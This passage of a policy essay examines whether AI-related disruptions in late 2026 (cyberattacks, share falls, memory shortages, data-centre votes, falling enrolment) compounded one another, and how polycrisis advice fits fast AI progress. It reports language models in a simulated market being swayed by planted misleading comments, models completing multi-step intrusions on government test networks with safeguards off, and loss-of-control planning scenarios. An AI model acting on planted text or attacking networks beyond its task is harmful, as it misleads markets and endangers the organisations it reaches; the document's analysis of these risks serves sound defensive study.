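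Kim and his co-authors also simulated hiring, with each firm ranking the same applicants and interviewing the top quarter. If 20 firms had chosen at random, only about 0.3 percent of applicants would have received no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 percent received none. Not all of these rejections were mistakes, since good recruiters would also agree that some applicants were unsuitable. But an applicant whom the models misjudge has few other employers to turn to, and if this happened across an economy, it could add to the unemployment and alienation that Bales describes.

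### Shared models in financial markets

In finance, similarity between AI models can prevent a crisis or cause one. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven language models 64 trading scenarios. They measured how each model responded to the gap between an asset's price and its true value, then compared the behaviour that the gap didn't explain. This behaviour was correlated across models, and more capable models were more alike.

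The reason this matters is in a formula. If N traders each deviate with variance σ², and the average correlation between them is ρ, the variance of their average deviation is

(1 − ρ)σ²/N + ρσ²

Only the first term shrinks as more traders join, because independent mistakes cancel out. In the experiment, a single model had a variance of 0.021, and adding more models could not bring the variance below 0.010. The variance would be about 0.0002 with 100 independent traders, but nearly 50 times as large with 100 traders as similar as these models.

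Ross and colleagues then simulated a market in which language models traded alongside traders who bought and sold at random. When the models had accurate information, the price followed the asset's true value more closely as the models' share of the market grew. The models' agreement helped because they were all correcting the same error in the price.

In another version, every model read eight comments per round claiming that the stated value was 25 to 30 percent too high. The price became less accurate as the models' share grew, until the average error was five to seven times the baseline. One model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, moved the price in the right direction only 42 percent of the time, compared with 100 percent when the comments were harmless.

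This shows how one AI-related harm could lead to another. Disinformation that would fool a few human investors could move a whole market if most traders used similar models and read the same news. However, the experiment was close to a worst case. The comments all agreed and told the models to trade on a lower figure, no trader had a different source of information, and each simulated market used only one family of models. The evidence that more capable models are more similar also comes from only seven models.

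Nagaraj and Lee (2026), two economists at the US Federal Reserve, develop the theory further in *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*. They treat a shared model as a risk that a financial system can't diversify away, however many firms it has. They distinguish this from contagion, in which one firm's AI agent passes a problem to another's. Separating the agents limits contagion but doesn't help if they all have the same flaw. Attackers also gain more from a flaw they can exploit at every firm at once, so a shared model may attract attacks that a variety of models would not.

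Nagaraj and Lee conclude that monitoring can't remove the shared risk, and that the only way to remove it is to limit dependence on any one model beforehand. For irreversible harm, this conclusion rests partly on their assumption that review can't stop the harmful action in time. That assumption wouldn't hold for a bank that could delay large payments for an hour. Their numbers are illustrative and don't come from real markets.

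However, Lee's earlier work with Anne Hansen, which the paper cites, found that AI agents herded (copied other traders) less than human professionals did. This suggests that AI could weaken one kind of amplification. The common driver remains, because two traders who use the same model can still make the same mistake even if they never look at each other.

The danger may also extend beyond professional traders. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (2026) considers millions of AI agents that advise ordinary savers and rely on the same few models. If the agents all recommended selling on the same day, prices would fall, which could make the advice look correct and persuade more people to sell.

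Nobody knows how close real markets are to this situation. The Financial Stability Board's report on monitoring AI in finance (2025) includes a case study of firms' reliance on a few critical suppliers. According to Insurance Journal's *AI's Growth Leaves Financial Regulators Struggling to Catch Up* (2025), the board found that dependence on outside suppliers and correlations between markets were particularly hard to monitor, partly because data was scarce. Regulators can't estimate ρ for a real market until they know which firms use which models, and for which decisions.

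## Did the AI disruptions of 2025 and 2026 make one another worse?

Regulators lack the data to measure how closely AI has linked markets, but the events of late 2026 allow a rougher test. Between September and December, AI-assisted cyberattacks increased, AI shares fell sharply, memory chips ran short, American towns voted against data centres, and colleges reported a steep drop in computer science students. AI may have contributed to all five, but they would form a polycrisis only if they also worsened one another.

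### Five disruptions in one autumn

On 24 November the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in AI-assisted attacks (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Attackers were adapting software that security teams had written to test their own defences, and running it with cheap open models. They worked faster and at lower cost, but exploited no new kinds of weakness. Three weeks earlier, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) had reported that experts had not yet seen a rise in attacks to match the number of software flaws being found. Both reports could be right if victims take weeks to notice and report an attack.

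Japan has firmer numbers. Its privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, compared with fewer than 200 a month in the spring, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is at least seven times the spring's daily rate, but it is unclear how many attackers used AI. On 5 December the FBI warned that AI-enabled campaigns had been targeting critical infrastructure worldwide since at least October, as Newsweek reported in *FBI issues new warning over AI cyberattacks* (2026).

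In finance, borrowing grew while share prices fell. The Bank of England estimated that the largest cloud companies would issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, more than twice the 2025 total, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That is about 8 percent of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings. The Nasdaq Composite, an American share index dominated by technology companies, reached a record on 6 October, then fell nearly 12 percent by 5 November. On 4 December it was about half a percent lower still, based on the closing figure in Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens* (2026).

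AI data centres also need huge amounts of memory. The market researcher IDC says supply agreements and AI orders now take about half of the available capacity, as Android Authority reported in *New report says your next phone could be up to 30% more expensive in 2027* (2026). IDC expects the average smartphone to cost about 29 percent more in 2026 than in 2025, and sales of phones and PCs to fall by about 14 percent. Buyers of cheap phones will suffer most, as IDC expects about 180 million phones priced under $200 in 2027, a third of the 2025 number.

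On 3 November, American voters sided against data centres in 40 of 41 local contests, according to *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026). They approved 27 measures, including five full bans and twelve partial ones. Ohio held 21 of the contests, and 71 percent of Ohioans polled in October favoured a temporary ban on new data centres, according to *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states* (Trapnell, 2026).

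Undergraduate enrolment in computer and information science at American colleges fell by more than 12 percent in the autumn of 2026, according to the National Student Clearinghouse. Over two years, undergraduate enrolment in the field has fallen by 18 percent and graduate enrolment by 27 percent.

Probably none of these disruptions is a crisis as the Cascade Institute defines it, with sudden and serious harm to many people. The cyberattacks come closest. The votes to block data centres mainly disrupt the companies that wanted to build them and their lenders. They may not be harmful at all, since a town that blocks a data centre may be protecting its water supply. The record can therefore show whether AI-related problems interact, but not that a full polycrisis has occurred.

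### Which links have people claimed?

The table sorts the main links by type. Some are claims from news reports or regulators, and others follow from how the disruptions work.

| Link | Kind of interaction | Effect | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data centres strain power and water supplies, so voters oppose them | A stress in one system sets off a reaction in another | Amplifies | Fairly good, because voters give these reasons |
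| The election result makes investors sell AI shares | One disruption triggers another | Amplifies | Good that it contributed, poor on how much |
| Scarce memory cuts PC sales and Intel's share price | One disruption triggers another | Amplifies | Good for Intel, poor for the wider market |
| AI borrowing raises interest rates, which makes AI projects dearer | Feedback loop | Dampens the AI boom, but hurts other borrowers | Tentative |
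| Opposition and dearer finance slow the building of data centres | Disruptions act on their own driver | Dampens | Good for single projects, too early for the industry |
| Slower building frees memory for phones and PCs | One disruption eases another | Dampens | Plausible, but prices have yet to show it |
| Cyberattacks set off a financial crisis | Possible trigger | Would amplify | Warnings from regulators |
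| Cyberattacks and share falls come in the same months | Common driver | Neither | Good for a shared origin in AI, none for a direct link |
| AI puts students off computer science | Common driver | Neither | Weak, because the enrolment data don't include reasons |

### From the ballot box to the stock market

The link that attracted the most attention runs from politics to finance. The Democrats won control of Congress on Tuesday 3 November. On Thursday the Nasdaq fell 5.5 percent, and the Nasdaq 100, which covers its largest non-financial companies, lost $2.5 trillion in value, according to The Straits Times' *Blue tsunami wipes out US$2.5 trillion from Nasdaq* (2026). Reuters' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) attributed the fall to fears that the Democrats' victory would stall construction of AI infrastructure.

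Share prices depend on expected profits, so they can fall long before anyone cancels a data centre. If states delay permits, chipmakers will sell fewer chips, and small cloud companies that borrowed to build will wait longer for the income they need to repay their loans. Analysts at the bank UBS estimated that pauses in construction could put around 30 percent of the US data centre capacity expected in 2028 at risk. The price of insurance against a default by CoreWeave, one of these smaller companies, rose to a record.

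However, if the election was such bad news for AI, it is odd that so much of the market took a day to react. The Dow Jones index rose 3 percent on Wednesday, when investors already knew the result. That was its best day after a midterm election in 44 years, according to *Wall Street's best post-midterm rally in 44 years lasted just one day* (Gioino, 2026).

But some stocks did react that same Wednesday. The electricity producer Vistra fell 14 percent, and Vertiv, which makes power and cooling equipment for data centres, fell 13 percent. Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell only 3 percent, and some of the large companies that pay for the data centres rose. This pattern is the best evidence for the link, because a general loss of faith in AI should have hurt all of these companies, whereas a fear of construction bans would hurt the builders' suppliers first and might even help the companies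 that would be spending less.

The cause of Thursday's much larger fall is harder to identify. Asian markets had dropped overnight, with South Korea's main index losing more than 5 percent, and some chip companies had reported weak earnings. Reuters also cited higher interest rates, which had made it hard for smaller AI firms to raise money since the summer, and doubts about whether AI spending would ever pay off. EconoTimes' *U.S. Stocks Erase Midterm Gains* (2026) says the coverage "did not establish the election as the sole cause".

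AI shares had also been falling for weeks. The Nasdaq dropped 2.58 percent in a single October session over the cost of AI infrastructure, according to The News International's *US tech stocks tumble as AI spending jitters spark market sell-off* (2026). It was already about 7 percent below its October record before trading began on Thursday 5 November, so more than half of its slide through that day came before the losses that investors blamed on the election.

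Reporters usually have to explain a fall in the market, and they often attribute it to whatever happened last. In September, for example, CBS News' *Tech stocks slump after AI execs call for industry slowdown* (2026) connected a 147-point drop in the Nasdaq to warnings from the heads of AI companies. The drop was only about half a percent, and the index can easily fall that much on a day without news.

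The Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published three weeks after the election, attributes volatile asset prices partly to uncertainty about AI companies' future earnings and the pace of data centre development. Politics therefore probably made the financial trouble worse, but nobody has shown by how much. Researchers could begin to estimate the effect by comparing companies whose projects are in states that elected opponents of data centres with similar companies that build elsewhere.

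The 41 local contests took place in only 10 states and mostly affected single towns. Investors had more to fear from new governors and members of Congress, who could delay projects across a whole state or the country. Many Americans were angry about data centres, but people also voted for the Democrats for other reasons. *The Great AI Trade + Blue Wave Mash-Up* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) reports that 56 percent of voters in an NBC exit poll called data centres a major or crucial factor in their vote, though voters can name several major factors at once.

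### A scenario from the Cascade Institute

Five months before the election, the Cascade Institute had described a similar chain of events in *AI Infrastructure and Data Centre Risks for Canadian Financial Institutions* (Collins, 2026), which assessed how AI could affect Canada's banks, insurers and pension funds. The report is part of the institute's polycrisis programme and is the closest thing to an official application of the polycrisis framework to AI.

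Collins divides the risks into three layers. One is operational risk, which arises because financial firms rely on AI and on the companies that host it. Three American companies (Amazon, Microsoft and Google) control about two-thirds of the global cloud infrastructure market, so a long outage at one of them could disrupt several Canadian banks at once.

AI creates investment risk because so much money depends on it. Seven technology companies make up over 30 percent of the value of the S&P 500, the main index of large American companies, so a Canadian pension fund that tracks the index is heavily invested in them. Chouiekh (2026) found in *The Big Six’s visible—and invisible—bets on the AI data-centre boom* that Canada's six biggest banks also hold at least US$37 billion in American-listed data centre and digital infrastructure firms. This is a small share of the banks' combined assets, which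 run to trillions.

The third layer, which Collins calls downstream risks, covers the effects of AI on politics, jobs, public information and relations between countries. He thinks financial institutions are least prepared for these risks, partly because they treat each one separately. He recommends that they map how the risks interact and test how their loans to data centres would hold up in a downturn.

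To show how the layers could combine, Collins imagines a severe drought in a region with many data centres. The drought reduces the water available for cooling while air conditioning strains the power grid, so operators have to cut back, and services that banks rely on get worse. The drought also draws attention to how much water and power AI uses, which increases opposition and leads to new restrictions. Investors then lower their expectations for data centres, share prices fall, and the losses spread to everyone who owns the same shares or follows the same indexes.

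In November, something like the second half of this chain happened without a drought. Public opposition grew, investors reconsidered how many data centres companies would be able to build, and share prices fell. Collins deserves some credit for anticipating this, since many investors seem to have been surprised. But opposition was already blocking projects when he wrote, and he listed enough other chains, including a Chinese invasion of Taiwan that cut off the supply of chips, that one would probably turn out partly right.

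The last step mostly did not happen. On 5 November four of the S&P 500's 11 sectors rose, including the makers of everyday consumer goods, according to Gioino. The Bank of England found that weaknesses in the financial system had amplified some price movements within markets over the previous few months, but that spillovers between markets were "limited". The cascade reached other shares but few other markets, so it was much milder than the one Collins describes.

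He also asserts more than he demonstrates. He writes that interacting risks create vulnerabilities greater than the sum of their parts, but he doesn't estimate the harm in either case. Every arrow in his scenarios makes things worse, but in the drought example, new restrictions would leave more water and power for everyone else, which should ease the shortage that started the chain.

One of his real cases is more persuasive. In March 2026, Iranian drones struck data centres in the United Arab Emirates, damaging infrastructure that AI relies on. Within days, the damage disrupted banking and payments in the region. The systems were linked, but the crisis began with the war, and AI did not cause it.

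### Intel and the price of memory

Intel had the worst day in its history on 30 October, when its shares fell 29 percent, as Lang and Uberti (2026) reported in *The Week the Cracks in the AI Trade Grew Deeper*. The company had forecast a long slowdown in PC sales, partly because the AI boom had made memory expensive. Voters had little to do with the fall in its shares.

AI companies buy up memory, which makes computers more expensive, so people buy fewer of them and Intel sells fewer processors. The forecast came from Intel, which knows its own orders, and IDC's figures are consistent with it. Still, the 29 percent fall in one day probably also reflected other worries about Intel.

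Intel's and CoreWeave's shares fell within a week of each other, and both falls helped bring down the Nasdaq. Intel suffered because AI companies were building so much, whereas CoreWeave suffered partly because investors feared that those companies would have to build less. If opposition does slow construction, memory should become cheaper, which would help Intel and anyone who needs a new phone. Someone who looked only at the index would see a single AI crisis getting worse, even though some parts of it might ease others.

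### Can the backlash slow the boom?

The most important dampening effects may be on the driver itself. By August, *Behind the Curtain* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) was calling opposition to data centres an "existential threat to AI". According to one study that Collins cites, local opposition had blocked $18 billion of American projects and delayed another $46 billion over two years. Another study found at least $156 billion blocked or stalled in 2025 alone. These estimates are so far apart that they probably count different things. Construction of new data centres in the United States fell in 2025 for the first time since 2020, partly because of permit delays.

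Data centres banned in one town may be built in the next, so the effect on the whole industry will be smaller than these figures suggest. The effect will also take time, because a great deal of capacity is due to open in 2027 whatever voters want, and Rike and Buchanan expect the uncertainty to begin with 2028. Slower building may not slow the growth of AI capability in proportion, because developers can also get more out of the computers they have.

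Higher borrowing costs could also slow AI investment. The Bank of England suggests that this investment may be pushing up interest rates around the world by increasing demand for capital. Higher rates make new data centres more expensive to finance, which creates a dampening loop. There are already signs of caution. Reuters cites a Bloomberg report that Microsoft was tightening oversight of some projects that smaller cloud companies were building for it.

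But AI is only one reason for higher rates. The Bank attributes more of the rise to the conflict in the Middle East, which has raised energy prices and inflation. Investors also worry about government debt. Without AI, rates would probably still have risen, and some of the financial strain of 2026 would still have happened.

The same loop that dampens the AI boom can hurt people who have nothing to do with AI. When rates rise, a family renewing its mortgage pays more, and so does an indebted government. According to the Bank, higher rates and costs are leaving some households less able to absorb another shock.

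Opposition to data centres has probably worsened the financial trouble, but that trouble could in turn slow construction and remove some of the reasons for opposition. Some analysts told reporters that political resistance could deflate an AI bubble without bursting it.

They may be right, but much depends on how quickly construction slows. If companies build 10 percent fewer data centres each year than they planned, lenders have time to adjust. If several states halt construction in the same month, the smaller companies may default on loans they took out expecting rapid growth. AI investment is also helping to keep the world economy growing, so a sudden stop would do damage well beyond the technology industry and could itself trigger a crisis.

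### Cyberattacks and empty classrooms

The cyberattacks appear to have little connection with the fall in share prices beyond their common origin. More capable models help attackers, and the prospect of such models also persuaded investors to fund data centres, possibly too many. In its December post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), the NCSC attributes the changed risk to the "unrelenting progress" of the most advanced models.

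Regulators worry that cyberattacks could disrupt the financial system. The chair of the Financial Stability Board warned about this in August. The Bank of England adds that financial firms increasingly depend on the same technologies and suppliers, so one successful attack could affect many of them. These warnings are a good reason to prepare, but they aren't evidence that cyberattacks have already made financial disruption worse.

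The danger also seems to be prompting a response. Collins recounts that in April, after the AI company Anthropic announced that its Mythos model had found thousands of software flaws, the US Treasury Secretary and the chair of the Federal Reserve called in the heads of large banks to make sure they were taking precautions. Software makers have since fixed flaws at record rates. AI has helped them find the flaws, so the same driver is strengthening both attackers and defenders.

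The enrolment figures are the weakest item on the list. The Clearinghouse counts students but doesn't ask why others stayed away, and the connection to AI came mostly from press coverage. The Indian newspaper Business Standard, for example, ran the headline *Student enrolment in US computer science programmes falls as AI takes jobs* (2026).

It is a reasonable guess that AI's effect on jobs put students off computer science. Collins cites a Stanford study which found that employment of workers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by 16 percent, relative to others, in the occupations most exposed to AI. A teenager who hears that new programmers can't find work may well choose another subject. But the same report describes the evidence on the wider labour market as inconclusive, and computer science enrolment also fell for years after the dot-com crash, for reasons unrelated to AI. Graduate programmes,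 which lost the most students, enrol many people from abroad, so visa rules may have contributed.

Even if AI did put students off, the drop in enrolment would be another effect of the same driver. Nobody has shown that it worsened the cyberattacks or the share falls, or that either caused it. In the short run the drop may help graduates, because fewer of them will compete for scarce junior jobs. In ten years it could leave employers short of experienced engineers, including people who can defend networks. Such a shortage would be a slow stress, and it is far too early to look for it.

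### Amplification or a common driver?

A common cause, the rise in AI capability and the spending that followed it, explains most of what happened. It is enough to account for more attacks, scarce memory, heavy borrowing and angry neighbours in the same few months. There is reasonable evidence that one disruption made another worse in two cases. Scarce memory hurt Intel, and the election result made investors more worried about AI companies that were already in trouble. On present evidence, neither effect is large enough to show that the disruptions did more harm together than they would have done separately.

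The way people compile such a list also makes connections easier to find. Anyone who searches a few months of news for AI-related trouble will find plenty, just as historians find plenty of disasters in the 1640s. A fair test would include the months in which attacks rose but shares did not fall, as well as the AI-related problems that eased.

Little of the data needed to answer this question exists yet. Only 24 percent of financial authorities collect data on how the industry is adopting AI, and 43 percent have no plans to start within two years, according to a Cambridge survey reported by Global News. The cyber agencies' warnings contain little information about the cost of the attacks. Without figures on harm, researchers cannot tell whether the disruptions did more damage together than they would have done separately.

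AI companies' debt is where the disruptions are most likely to amplify one another more strongly. The Bank of England describes AI financing as increasingly complex, circular and opaque, and thinks this makes stress in one area more likely to spread to another. It also sees a growing risk that several weaknesses will cause trouble at the same time, which is very close to what Homer-Dixon and his co-authors meant by synchronous failure. If a company like CoreWeave defaulted and its lenders then refused credit to sound businesses outside AI, researchers could trace the link from one loan to the next.

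## Does the framework's advice hold when the driver is fast-moving AI?

Lawrence and his co-authors ended their 2024 paper on polycrisis with three recommendations for governments. Officials should manage the interactions between crises, because a policy that eases one crisis may worsen another. They should restructure the systems that spread crises by adding buffers, encouraging variety and cutting risky links. They should also look for points where a small action could have a large effect. In 2025, Lawrence and colleagues added that analysts should track stresses, because nobody can predict when or where a trigger will occur.

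The advice to track stresses assumes that they build over years or decades, which may be much too slow for AI.

### Is AI too fast to track as a stress?

Some of the clearest measurements of AI's pace in 2026 come from cybersecurity. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) builds simulated computer networks to test how well AI models can attack them. In April, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended company network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. According to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*, a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 and broke into a simulated industrial control system that no earlier model had breached.

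AISI then built a harder network, Zero Energy, with better security and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol never did, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, as Constantin reported in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026).

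The test was easier than a real attack. AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a setup error gave the models a head start, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. The test therefore doesn't show that a criminal with the public version could break into a well-run company.

A test like this can also make steady progress look like a leap, because a long attack fails if any step fails. A model that gets each of 32 steps right 90 percent of the time, and can't retry, will complete the attack about 3 percent of the time. At 98 percent per step, it will succeed about half the time. Tests with more levels of difficulty show a less dramatic change. The security company Irregular reports in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* that GPT-6 Astra solved 39 percent of the company's hard challenges, compared with 17 percent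 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and that neither solved any at the highest level. But the leap may be what matters to a network's owner, because an attack that fails at step 30 does much less damage than one that succeeds.

In November 2025 AISI estimated that AI's cyber capability was doubling every 8 months. By February 2026 it had cut the estimate to 4.7 months, according to gentic.news. AI may be improving faster still at some of the work that produces better AI. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI models choose experiments on eight research tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best of 24 recruited experts on each task, and the models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

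The table shows how much a capability would grow at each of these rates over some periods that matter to planners. The last period, two years, is the horizon of the UK's National Security Risk Assessment. Mengesha, Collins and colleagues point out in *Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) that the assessment leaves out emerging risks further away than that.

| Period | Doubling every 8 months | Doubling every 4.7 months | Doubling every 3 months |
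|---|---|---|---|
| 5 months (time taken to build Zero Energy) | 1.5 times | 2.1 times | 3.2 times |
| 12 months (gap between annual risk reports) | 2.8 times | 5.9 times | 16 times |
| 24 months (horizon of the UK assessment) | 8 times | 34 times | 256 times |

These figures are arithmetic, not forecasts. The three-month rate in particular rests on less than a year of data about one narrow skill. But a planner who expected cyber capability to double every 8 months, when it was doubling every 4.7, would underestimate it by a factor of more than four after two years.

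Forecasters have made errors in that direction. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of predictions about AI. Superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions, made some of the largest errors. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualised revenue by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count the two companies had passed that by July. AI experts did better but still underestimated the pace, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Eighteen months is a short record, and a future slowdown could reverse the pattern. But experts' views have been unstable for longer than that. Lawrence and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which AI researchers gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put the date at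 2060.

AI capability therefore fits the institute's definition of a stress poorly, but many of the weaknesses that AI exploits fit it well. NCSC's *Cyber chief* warns that "tech on the cheap" has left organisations with longstanding weaknesses for AI to find. A hospital's old software, its reliance on one cloud company and its unfilled security jobs all took years to build up, and an auditor could measure them today. Tracking stresses is still good advice for these problems.

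For AI itself, analysts also need to measure what AI can do. The indicators that Lawrence and colleagues suggest for the spread of AI are mostly incident databases, along with an index of companies' safety efforts, and none of them measures this. Incident counts rise only after people have been harmed, whereas AISI's tests can reveal a dangerous ability before criminals use it widely.

Capability tests also go out of date quickly. The Zero Energy range took five months to build, and models solved it the first time AISI used it. "We expected this range to hold for a lot longer," wrote Henry de Zoete, AISI's chief executive. A test that the best models always pass can't show how much better the next ones are. Annual reviews are too slow. fromIT's *An AI model hacked a hardened test network* reports that the NCSC now considers a cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier likely to be out of date.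 Repeating such an analysis whenever a model passes an important test would make more sense.

### Does AI add more to the load or to the capacity?

Bales expects harms from AI to exhaust the people who deal with them, but AI can also do some of their work. In October 2026 Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced that Claude had written machine-checkable proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries. Such a proof shows that a program can't fail in a specified way. One shows that certain test programs built from a library for RISC-V chips can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. Experts once needed 20 person-years to verify the core of a single operating system, according to Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026).

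Proofs of this kind permanently remove some of the flaws that attackers look for, and in some cases Claude fixed bugs before writing the proofs. But a proof covers only the property it states, so a program with no memory errors will still let in anyone who has the right password. Martin reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (2026) that in security tests that summer, AI models built by four companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google) had reached real systems, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed passwords and other credentials.

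Much of the capacity to stop these attacks already exists. The NCSC said in November that good security practice would prevent nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it had seen, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (2026). The agency's own post on the subject is titled *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. If the agency is right, the main problem is that many organisations don't follow advice that experts have given for years, which is partly reassuring because nobody has to invent a new defence.

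However, the NCSC was describing past attacks. A week later, AISI reported that models had broken into Zero Energy, which follows many of the best practices in cyber defence. The test had no human defenders, who might have noticed the intrusion, so the two findings don't contradict each other. But good practice may stop a smaller share of attacks once criminals have models as capable as those AISI tested.

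Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, has explained why defenders can't use AI as freely as attackers can. An attacker's program gets a clear signal when it breaks in and can try again if it fails, but a defender's program may get no clear signal of whether it has made a network safer. The defender's program also works on live systems, so a bad change can cause the outage it was meant to prevent. Chismon therefore argues that a person has to weigh each action and take responsibility for it.

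An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose someone discloses a software flaw, and attackers need 30 days to exploit it. Defenders take 10 days to write a fix and another 10 to test and approve it, finishing with 10 days to spare. If AI makes both the attack and the writing of the fix ten times as fast, attackers need 3 days and the fix takes 1, but testing and approval still take 10. The defenders finish on day 11, 8 days too late. To finish by day 3, they would have to cut testing and approval to 2 days.

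Which effect is larger therefore depends mainly on how much of the response still has to wait for people. Proofs are close to the best case for defenders, because a computer can check them and nobody has to experiment on a live system. Deciding whether to disconnect a hospital during an attack is close to the worst case, because people have to weigh the consequences. The outcome also depends on whether improvements reach the organisations that need them most. A criminal can use a new tool on the day it appears, but a verified library protects a small charity only after someone has installed it.

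The same bottleneck probably exists outside cybersecurity. AI could help a benefits office read claims faster after a wave of job losses, but the office would still need a budget, and courts would still have to hear the appeals. Chismon advises starting with low-risk uses, such as summarising intelligence for human analysts. The NCSC suggests judging any further automation by its reach and impact, how critical the system is, and how predictable and reversible the action would be. This advice is sensible, but it means defenders will often adopt AI more slowly than attackers do.

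### Which of the recommendations suit AI?

The advice to manage interactions also applies to cyber defence. The NCSC now wants organisations to install security fixes within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change*. This gives attackers less time to exploit a flaw, but it also leaves less time to find mistakes in the fix. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals worldwide. If every organisation installs fixes within hours, a similar mistake could again reach most of them before anyone notices. Officials who think only about hackers might miss this danger.

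Mapping every possible interaction would still be a poor use of governments' time. The events of late 2026 had more to do with a common driver than with disruptions worsening one another, and nobody can yet measure most of the links. An easier first step is for a government to list the people and agencies that each of its emergency plans relies on, then see which ones appear in several plans. It could do this without knowing why the emergencies might coincide.

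Of the framework's recommendations, changing the structure of systems best suits a fast and unpredictable driver, because a buffer can work against triggers that nobody has foreseen. Lawrence and his co-authors suggest, for instance, making communication systems better able to survive the failure of power grids and satellites, and their reasoning applies whatever causes the failure. A hospital that can work on paper for three days is better prepared for an AI-assisted attack, a faulty update or a flood. Some links are also quick to cut. KBY Technologies reports that the NCSC wants organisations to expose less of their networks to the internet, which a company can start doing the same week.

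The advice to maintain variety is less straightforward, because uniformity can make systems easier to protect. If 1,000 programs use one library, a flaw in it endangers all of them, but a single proof that the library is correct can protect them all. If each program had its own code for the same job, an attacker would need many different methods, but defenders would need up to 1,000 proofs. Uniformity may be better for small, stable software that someone has verified. Variety is more valuable where nobody can check the whole system, as with the AI models that banks use to judge risk, although models from different companies still share many errors.

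The search for points of leverage has a similar difficulty. In theory, researchers would find these points on a map of how global systems are connected, but no reliable map exists. These points are easier to find in AI because so much of it depends on a few developers, chipmakers and cloud companies. Officials don't need a sophisticated model to see that rules for these companies would affect many users at once, but so would a badly designed rule or a shutdown ordered by mistake. Lawrence and colleagues treat concentration as a source of vulnerability because a shock to one large hub can disable a whole network.

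### Planning for what governments must be able to do

Mengesha and colleagues propose preparing for AI crises through *capability-based planning*, which doesn't depend on good forecasts. Defence planners already use this method, which starts with the abilities a government would need in many different futures. Governments usually rank threats by likelihood and harm instead, then prepare for those at the top. An influenza pandemic topped the UK's risk register from 2008 to 2020, yet the preparations didn't allow for people spreading a virus without symptoms, as happened with Covid-19.

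In this scheme, a capability is an action applied to a target, such as cutting off access to a deployed AI model. Mengesha and colleagues drew up a list of 65. They also collected 28 scenarios in four classes: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, biological threats and cyberattacks. To avoid choosing only the stories that seemed most likely, they varied three features within each class, such as whether anyone intended the outcome. They then asked five questions about each capability in each scenario:

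- Does the scenario create a need for it?
- Could a competent government improvise it in time?
- Would the response fail without it?
- How effective would it be?
- How much harm would it do to other people?

The pilot covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities, with at most two ratings each, so its results are only suggestive. Two capabilities, mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries, ranked near the top under almost every rule for setting priorities. If a larger study confirmed this, a government could start with these two before its experts agreed on which AI danger was most likely. That would be useful given how unreliable Todd found forecasts to be.

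The order changed when Mengesha and colleagues counted only actions that could alter the course of a crisis without doing severe harm. Mobilising institutions met this standard in 4 percent of scenarios, while containing an AI system's deployment met it in 32 percent. The most widely useful preparations therefore mostly differ from the leverage points that Lawrence and his co-authors recommend looking for, and a government would need some of both.

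The scheme has a serious gap as a guide to polycrisis, because each scenario belongs to a single class. Mengesha and colleagues also did not vary whether the government is already dealing with another emergency. This makes coordination's high rank somewhat worrying, since the officials who would be useful in almost any crisis are also the ones most likely to be needed in two crises at once.

The gap matters more because, in some of their loss-of-control scenarios, 12 of the 13 capabilities were indispensable, so the response could fail if any one was missing. If each of the 12 independently had a 95 percent chance of working, the chance that all of them would work is only about 54 percent. If a separate crisis distracted the same institutions and moderately reduced each chance, to 85 percent, the response would have about a 14 percent chance of success.

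Planners could fill the gap by adding a feature for whether another crisis is already under way. This would double the number of combinations to rate from 1,820 to 3,640, and Mengesha and colleagues say that experts' time is already the main limit. Planners could therefore start with only the coordination capabilities, where a conflict is most likely.

Mengesha and colleagues also recommend that governments name a lead institution for each class of AI crisis in advance, and check their working relationships with AI companies and allies. Both steps are cheap. But if a cyberattack and a disease outbreak happened together, two lead institutions would have claims on the same laboratories, police and ministers, and someone would need the authority to decide between them.

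### What did governments do in 2026?

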